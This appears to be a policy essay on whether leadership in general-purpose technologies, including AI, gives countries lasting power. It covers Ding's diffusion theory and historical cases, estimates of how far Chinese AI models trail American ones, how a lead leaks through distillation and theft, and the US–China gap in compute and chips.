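Two of the industries, cars and electricity, also developed too late. In 1900 the United States had only 8,000 cars, and Henry Ford did not install his moving assembly line until 1913. American electricity supply grew quickly, but the largest productivity gains came after 1919, once factories had widely adopted electric motors.

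Germany excelled in chemicals, and leading-sector theorists often cite the industry as the reason for its rise. But British chemists invented the first aniline dyes, and German firms then perfected the processes and made them profitable. Germany's success therefore depended partly on following Britain, even though the industry was new and grew fast. Germany also supplied about half of the world's exports of electrical products, but the United States, which exported less, used more. In 1900 it had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which came second. The United States earned only 8 percent of its national income from foreign trade in 1913, compared with 26 percent for Britain, so export profits can hardly have driven American growth.

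Ding attributes the American lead mainly to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. Accurate tools let factories make interchangeable parts, which workers no longer had to file by hand to fit each product. The main inventions were the turret lathe, from 1845, and the universal milling machine, from 1861, but improved versions spread from the sewing machine industry to bicycles and then cars between 1880 and 1910. McCormick, the maker of harvesting machines, fully adopted interchangeable parts only in the early 1880s. Industries that could use machine tools employed 95,000 American workers in 1850 and almost 1.5 million in 1910.

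The machine-tool industry stayed small. In 1914 it had 409 firms and an output of about $31.5 million, while American car-makers produced about $503 million worth of cars. Anyone looking for the most valuable new industry would have overlooked machine tools, because most of their benefits went to the industry's customers. An AI company could similarly transform its country's economy without earning much, in which case its profits would be a poor measure of AI's effect on that economy.

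Steel is the hardest industry for Ding to explain away. American output grew from a fifth of Britain's in 1871 to 4.6 times Britain's in 1912, which matches the timing of the American rise well. Ding replies that tonnage is a poor measure of technological superiority and that neither the United States nor Germany was the only source of the key inventions in steelmaking. That is a good answer to the claim that American inventors monopolised steel, but a country with several times as much steel can build more railways, ships and guns, whoever invented the process. The scale of American industry therefore probably mattered too.

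### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

In the 1980s Japan led the world in consumer electronics and was very strong in semiconductors and computer hardware. According to leading-sector theory, it should have overtaken the United States, as many Americans feared. Instead, its catch-up in income per head and productivity stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because its businesses used computers more widely than Japan's, helped by universities that trained many more computer scientists and software engineers.

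Japan's case matters most for Ding's theory because it separates invention from adoption. Britain and the United States each led in both to some extent, so their success could be due to either. Japan led in the new industries but lagged in using their products, and it did not overtake the United States. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make this point in their review of Ding's book, which is part of the *Asia Policy* roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

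In the same roundtable, David Kang offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people. With about half the population of the United States, it would have needed to produce roughly twice as much per person to match the American economy. He also blames Japanese politics and culture, which he thinks became too comfortable for painful reforms. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97 percent a year between 1990 and 2019.

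Ding replies that power depends on the combination of economic size and efficiency, and that Japan was a serious challenger by this measure. In the early 1990s its GDP (the total value of what an economy produces in a year) peaked at 71 percent of America's, and its GDP per head at about 85 percent. However, these two figures cannot be based on the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as America, so if its GDP was 71 percent of America's, its GDP per head would have been about 42 percent higher than America's. The 71 percent probably reflects exchange rates when the yen was very strong. If the 85 percent figure is right, Japan's economy was only about 43 percent as large as America's.

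Kang is right that Japan was unlikely ever to become the largest economy, with or without better use of computers. Its smaller population doesn't explain why it stopped catching up per person, and slow computerisation may be part of the reason. But Japan's population makes its case weaker evidence about great powers than it first appears. Population also makes China a more formidable challenger than Japan was, because China has about four times as many people as the United States and would need only a quarter of US output per person to match the US economy.

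### How strong the evidence for Ding's theory is

Ding has only three cases, and in two of them he has to choose carefully which technology to credit. Most people would name steam as the general-purpose technology of the first industrial revolution and electricity as that of the second. Ding finds that both spread too slowly to explain which countries rose, and credits mechanisation and machine tools instead. His evidence is good. But every period has several important technologies at different stages, so anyone using a theory that allows for delays of many decades can nearly always find one that matured at the right time. Even a sympathetic review, the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), lists electrification, chemicals and the internal combustion engine alongside interchangeable parts as causes of America's rise, although Ding argues that the first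 three made little difference before 1914.

Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory is of little use to governments unless they can tell in advance which technologies are general-purpose, and whether AI is one of them. Ding answers that researchers have developed ways to do this, though imperfect ones. One method takes all the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical fields they belong to. This measure could show early that AI is spreading into many fields, but not how much AI will raise productivity in them.

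Wei and Solingen raise a related objection about skill infrastructure. They argue that Ding does not specify what makes a training system effective, so there is a risk of inferring that a country had the right one because its technology spread. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact form such a system should take. He says the form has changed, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, while the purpose is still to spread engineering knowledge widely. He suggests that decentralised systems may do this better because they respond faster to demand, but he leaves that for others to test.

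The book does include a statistical test that goes beyond the great powers, comparing many countries to see whether those with stronger training in software engineering also adopted computers more widely. This guards against the possibility that Ding's theory fits only a few famous cases, but it doesn't test whether wider adoption makes a country more powerful than its rivals. Another reviewer, the historian Victor Seow, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption, since systems that look impressive from a distance often work unevenly in practice. Counting computers, or AI subscriptions, could easily overstate how much a country gets out of them.

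Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics. Adoption creates losers, who may resist it, and Ding has little to say about how governments overcome that resistance. If the causes of a country's rise take decades to work, few politicians will have a reason to act on them in time. Ding agrees that the politics deserve more study and adds that governments can at least avoid doing harm, for example by not turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He says his job was to find out how technology changes the balance of power, and that the rest is up to policymakers.

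These objections weaken Ding's theory, but they don't support its rival, leading-sector theory, which fits the timing of the British and American cases less well and wrongly predicts that Japan would overtake the United States. Its strict version, in which one country monopolises the key inventions, fits the American case especially badly. Ding's claim that broad technical training decides which countries rise is plausible, but less well supported than his case against monopoly.

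Neither theory implies that technological leadership is short-lived. Britain pulled ahead after 1815 and led for at least two generations, until the United States overtook it towards the end of the century. The United States has led for more than a century since. A country that became the leading user of AI could reasonably hope for a similarly long lead, and this is the best historical argument for taking the race seriously.

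But primacy did not give Britain dominance. Britain could not stop France from building its own engines or the United States from building a larger economy, and its export laws applied only to people and goods within its reach. Wei and Solingen point out that countries that excel at spreading technology do not always become hegemons, and ask whether technology is necessary but not sufficient for hegemony. In the historical cases, technology did much more to determine which country was strongest than to give that country control over the others.

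### What would have to be different for AI

Ding expects AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, and the outcome to depend on how well the United States and China spread it through their economies over many decades. In his book he judged the United States better placed to do so. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread.

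When a technology spreads slowly, how fast a country adopts it matters far more than when it starts, as Ding argues. Suppose a technology eventually raises a country's output by 50 percent, and the gains arrive evenly as it spreads. If the leader takes 50 years to adopt it fully, a country that starts a year later and adopts at the same pace is never more than one percentage point behind. A country that starts with the leader but takes 100 years is 25 points behind after 50 years.

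Now suppose AI spreads in five years. A follower that starts a year late falls ten points behind, as far as it would by starting ten years late with the slower technology, but it catches up fully by the sixth year. Rapid adoption by itself makes the advantage from a given head start larger but shorter-lived.

AI's ability to do research could change the pattern more deeply. Steam engines could not design better steam engines, and human engineers took most of a century to develop the machines and methods that made steam useful. An AI that could do this engineering work would shorten the delay. If it could also improve itself, the leader's gain might not level off at a fixed 50 percent and let the others catch up. The leader's output could keep growing faster than the follower's for as long as its AI remained better, which would give it an advantage closer to the one that leading-sector theory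 describes.

Such an AI would also weaken Ding's argument about skills, since a country would no longer need to train millions of engineers before it could use the technology. That would help followers as well as the leader. A British mechanic who emigrated to France could work in only one workshop at a time, but a country short of engineers could run many instances of any capable model it could buy or copy.

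## How long a lead in AI models lasts

How soon a follower can get a capable model depends on how far behind it is. Several organisations have estimated China's lag, and their figures for 2026 range from near-parity to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure it.

### Three ways to measure a lead

The simplest measure is the score gap, the difference between two models' results on the same benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) at a given time. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because few people know whether an 8-point gap on an index is large.

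Analysts therefore often convert scores into time. One method is to measure how long ago the leader's best model was only as good as the follower's best model is today. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. A second is to estimate the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. This is less certain because it is a forecast. A third is to fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The result depends less on who released a model most recently, but it can hide a real change of pace.

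Several figures below rely on item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. In the simplest version, the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. Analysts find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, which lets them compare models that were given different tests. The research group Epoch AI uses a version of this method to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

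Estimates of how long a lead lasts can depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index from January to late May 2026, which it reported as a lag of four months. But in another analysis, it found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a rise of 8 points takes 8/14 = 0.57 years, or about seven months.

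Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treated ties. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This favors the open model, since one that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The remaining month is within the margin of error, since Epoch's range for the score gap is 7 to 11 points, and 7 points at 14 a year is six months. So the best open models were probably better than the closed models of six months earlier, and hard to distinguish from those of four months earlier.

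### What the measurements found

Epoch AI also made the measurement that covers the longest period. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long ago the best American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, and it never fell below four months. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones closed, so the gap between the two countries closely resembled the gap between open and closed models.

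Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had largely closed. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 percent on a leaderboard in February 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7 percent.

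Percentages are a poor way to express this lead. Scores of this size are typical of leaderboards where people vote for the better of two answers, and the zero point on those scales is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would make the percentage gap much smaller without changing the predicted votes. The American lead was about 40 points, which on the usual scale means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small lead, but these votes mostly measure how well models handle everyday requests, where the best models are hardest to tell apart.

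The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap on harder tasks. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

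The gap varied greatly by subject. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper to being "3 to 6 months behind".

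The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and disputes its finding that the gap is widening, since an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. The suspicion is understandable, because when CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. CAISI's weighting also lowers V4 Pro's score. Each of the five subjects counts equally, and CAISI used only one benchmark each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, so two tests on which V4 Pro did badly make up 40 percent of the weight.

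On the other hand, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Eight months also seems about right for DeepSeek on the scores compiled by Epoch AI, which put V4 Pro less than a point below GPT-5, a model OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. But eight months seems too long for China as a whole. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out four days before V4 Pro, scored higher and was only five to six months behind.

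In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability, which matters more to national power than most benchmark subjects. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, which require long sequences of steps, it matched a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had caught up somewhat. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that GLM-5.2 matched the models of early 2026, which came before two American models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen.

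### From DeepSeek R1 to the end of 2026

Public opinion about the gap between American and Chinese AI has changed more abruptly than the gap itself. DeepSeek was little known outside China when it released R1 in January 2025 and said that it had trained the model for just $6 million. American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Nvidia alone lost almost $600 billion in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), whereas the best Chinese models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that earn American companies their money.

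On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in web design tests. In a broader ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. In the results Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks.

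scaling01 looked at which benchmarks Moonshot had chosen. Vision and agentic tasks (those where a model works through many steps by itself) made up 24 of the 35. There were none on cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and no serious mathematics. Measured on the Artificial Analysis index, which favours everyday usefulness, K3 was only about one and a half months behind. On Epoch's index, scaling01's estimate was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

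The scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow the same calculation for earlier models. The table covers five models that were China's best when they came out. In each row, the longer lag is measured from the release of the last American record-holder that scored lower than the Chinese model, and the shorter lag from the release of the first that scored higher.

| Chinese model | Released | Last US record-holder it beat | First US record-holder ahead of it | Lag in months |
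|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini (September 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 to 6.4 |
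| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 |

K3 narrowed the gap, but it came no closer to the frontier than R1 had, and there is no steady trend. The figures also slightly understate China's typical lag, because they measure it when China has just released its best model, and the lag then grows until the next release.

A week after K3 appeared, the British and American institutes published joint tests of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.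 It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes called these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark. Even so, the results suggest that the American lead had not vanished.

In the following months, Chinese and American sources described opposite trends. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report on Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, had put the score gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China could fall up to nine months behind, as Washington tightened its rules on renting out chips and American companies made their models harder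 to copy.

The nine-month figure is a projection, and the scores that accompany it may exaggerate how much the gap grew. In August, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so these scores don't show how much of the gap's increase from 3 points to 18 was real. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and expects the gap to have grown since Fable 5.2 came out.

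The newest estimate of the lag, which 80,000 Hours published on 1 December 2026, is six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. This is close to Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025, so the lag has changed little despite two years of supposed breakthroughs and setbacks.

China's position also no longer depends on a single company. By mid-August 2026, models from Alibaba and DeepSeek were within about two points of K3 on Epoch AI's index. Gul contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns leading. An American policy that crippled one of these Chinese developers would probably have little effect on how far China lags behind the United States.

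### How a lead leaks

The lag stays short partly because followers learn what is possible from each new American model, as they did from o1. They can also take the leader's knowledge more directly, in at least five ways.

Published research is the most open of these, and it is how the transformer reached everyone. A company can stop publishing, and the leading ones largely have. According to Caixin Global, the AI Index found that frontier models are now the least transparent, with developers hiding their training code, parameter counts and data. But if others respond by withholding their own research, the leader loses access to it, and 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 were Chinese.

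Open weights give a follower the finished model, and UK AISI points out that a developer cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded copies. Developers can prevent this by not publishing the weights, and the strongest American models are closed, so open weights currently probably spread Chinese advances more than American ones. The Decoder reports, for instance, that the American software company Cursor built its own coding model on a Chinese one. Chinese developers have also become more cautious. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability.

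Distillation is the channel that Americans complain about most. The follower sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which requires only a customer's access. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million conversations with its models through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to an entry in the writer Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

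Some indirect evidence supports the accusation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* observes that K3 was strong in general knowledge and programming but weak in hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking. But K3 may be weak there simply because Moonshot cared less about hacking than about coding, which customers pay for. Anthropic released Fable only 37 days before K3, so distillation from Fable could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training, although Moonshot could have used older models earlier. scaling01 concludes that distillation accounts for some of China's progress but that nobody outside the companies knows how much.

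Companies can defend against distillation by detecting and closing suspicious accounts, and by hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copiers. They can't stop it completely while they sell to the public. A company could keep its best model for itself or for vetted customers, but it would lose revenue and its country would lose some of the economic benefit of being ahead.

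Researchers who change employers take with them their knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed. The heads of research at some Chinese companies trained or worked in the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian mentions Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, but argues that such cases are unrepresentative. Of the Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87% were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and their researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

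The United States can best guard against leaks through departing researchers by remaining a good place to work. Britain tried to forbid skilled artisans from emigrating and failed, and a modern ban would also deter the foreigners on whom American laboratories depend. Qian puts the Chinese share of top AI researchers in the United States at 35.7 percent. But the country's appeal may be weakening, since the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Caixin Global. Even if few researchers return home, an important leak could still occur, because a few people can matter a great deal.

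Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up. The weights are a large file. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the model occupies 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A successful thief would catch up in a day, without repeating any of the research. Developers can keep the weights on isolated machines, limit how many employees have access to them and watch for unusually large transfers. A government that stole a model would have good reason to hide it, so the theft might not show up in the public measurements. But the thief would be half a year behind after half a year, unless it also learned how to build the next model or could steal again.

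One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that the American lead would grow from months to years if Washington fully cut off China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools. That is possible, but no one has seen a lead that long since 2023, partly because restricted technology has reached China despite the controls. Events in late 2026 will partly test this claim.

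### What the public figures leave out

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test, but American companies don't release everything they have. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up partly because American companies were holding back stronger models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the real gap. Unreleased models matter most for military work and AI research, which a laboratory or government can do without selling anything to the public.

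Benchmarks also tend to make followers look closer to the leader than they are, since a follower can score well by concentrating on what the tests cover and still be far behind at everything else. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Many companies, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for exactly the benchmarks on which they are behind, according to Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3*. The article accepts GLM-5.3's scores as genuine but describes the model as narrower than its American rivals.

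Followers can also compete on price. UK AISI compared the costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well on the short tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. A buyer who can wait five months for the same ability may get it for a small fraction of the price, which reduces what the leader can earn from being early.

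For someone hoping to dominate with a particular capability, the forward-looking gap is what matters, because it measures how long the leader will have that capability to itself. This gap can be much longer than the backward-looking one. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and found that it would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after that model was announced, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. On 1 December, almost eight months after the announcement, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equal "within months".

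A country can keep its lead in AI models even if rivals match every advance, as long as they stay the same amount of time behind. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026). The United States has led in this sense for nearly four years, although each advance stayed exclusive for less than a year or so.

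Six months is too short to rebuild an economy or an army around a new model, but it may be long enough to find and exploit weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. A lead of the same length is also worth more when models improve faster. When the best models were improving by 6 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points; at 14 points a year, it means a gap of about 8.

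## Computing power, chips and data

If one country controls the chips that AI needs, its companies can keep building and running better models, even if others quickly copy each one. This is the best argument that an AI lead could last, and its strength depends on how hard the chips are to make and how much of an advantage they give.

### The chip supply chain

American companies design the best AI chips. Epoch AI lists Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the leading American designers. Nvidia also has CUDA, the software that programmers use to run programs on its chips, whereas Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. China's leading designer is Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms equipment.

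Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese factories use older machines and have to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and riskier.

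TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, its process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC also has to discard a larger share of the chips it makes. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

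An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The South Korean company SK Hynix provides most of Nvidia's supply, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, has started making a type that Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Factories then package the processor and memory into a single unit, and 何 (2026) notes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all of this packaging happens in Taiwan.

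AI chips also need data centres and electricity, and China leads the United States only in electricity. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

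### What the compute ratios count

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute include about 7 to 1, 10 to 1 and 16 to 1, but they measure different things. Most analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak calculating speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022.

The ratio of 7 to 1 is based on where chips end up, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, the American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

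The ratio of 10 to 1 is partly a political target. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed export limits that would hold China's AI compute to 10 percent of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The actual ratio at the end of 2025 was also roughly 10 to 1, depending on whether smuggled chips are counted. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China then had about 2 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent, and that a third of China's were smuggled. If the United States had 75 percent of the world total, as Epoch AI estimated, the ratio was about 8 to 1 with the smuggled chips and 12 to 1 without them.

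According to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*, the ratio of 16 to 1 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and refers to training compute. The gap should be wider for training because training a frontier model takes large clusters of good chips, while smaller clusters can still serve users.

Ratios of chip production are higher still. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, a ratio of 26 to 1. These ratios leave out the foreign chips that China buys, rents or smuggles, so they indicate how China would fare if it had to rely on its own chips.

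None of these figures is precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two independent methods, counting chips and estimating how much compute Chinese models require. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident only that this was within an order of magnitude of the true number.

Peak speed also understates how much better new chips are at serving models to users. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's raw AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 73 percent of that capacity but only 50 percent of the raw compute, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). American rules bar Blackwell chips from China, so the American lead in serving users is probably larger than 7 to 1.

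### Why the models are only months apart

The best Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, which seems far too short a lag if American companies have 16 times the compute. The main reason is that AI progresses so quickly that even a 16-fold gap in compute amounts to only about a year of progress.

What a developer can achieve depends on its *effective compute*, which is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If the supply of compute also grows 2.6-fold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 6 × 2.6 = 15.6. A follower with the same algorithms but a fraction 1/R of the leader's compute is then behind by

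lag in years = ln R / ln 15.6

With a 16-fold American advantage in compute (R = 16), the lag is about 12 months. IFP got 13 months using Epoch AI's capabilities index. If algorithms did not improve, the lag would be ln 16 / ln 2.6, or nearly three years. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, doubling the American advantage would add only about three months to the 12-month lag.

The calculation assumes that new algorithms reach China immediately. If American companies kept theirs secret, China would be further behind. But China also gains from distillation, which lets its companies imitate American models. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of the 13-month gap, though the exact share is uncertain. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, and under the formula a fourfold increase is also worth about six months.

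Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 29,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That many chips would be only 1 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, so China has enough to train a model of this size. But it doesn't have enough for all the experiments that come before the final run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

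National totals also exaggerate the gap between individual developers. The top laboratories use only a small share of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that a single Chinese project with nearly all of the country's chips would have 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent, at most twice as much. Chinese companies compete with one another and have not pooled their chips, but the Chinese government could try to make them do so if it thought the race was close to being decided.

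American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. A company trains a model once, but it needs more chips as it gains users. Chinese developers publish most of their best models, so many of their users run them on someone else's hardware. A shortage of chips may therefore reduce China's revenue and the number of people it can serve long before it lowers benchmark scores. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI.

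### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies also use chips that are not counted in some of the ratios. Until November 2026, they could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries, even though Nvidia was not allowed to sell them those chips. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model, according to 80,000 Hours.

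ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total compute in November 2026 and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share of total compute at more than a third, so these estimates are rough. Including rented chips would reduce the 7 to 1 ratio to about 5.6 to 1, a difference of only about a month by the formula above. But rented clusters are larger and more modern than most of those in China, so they probably matter more than this suggests.

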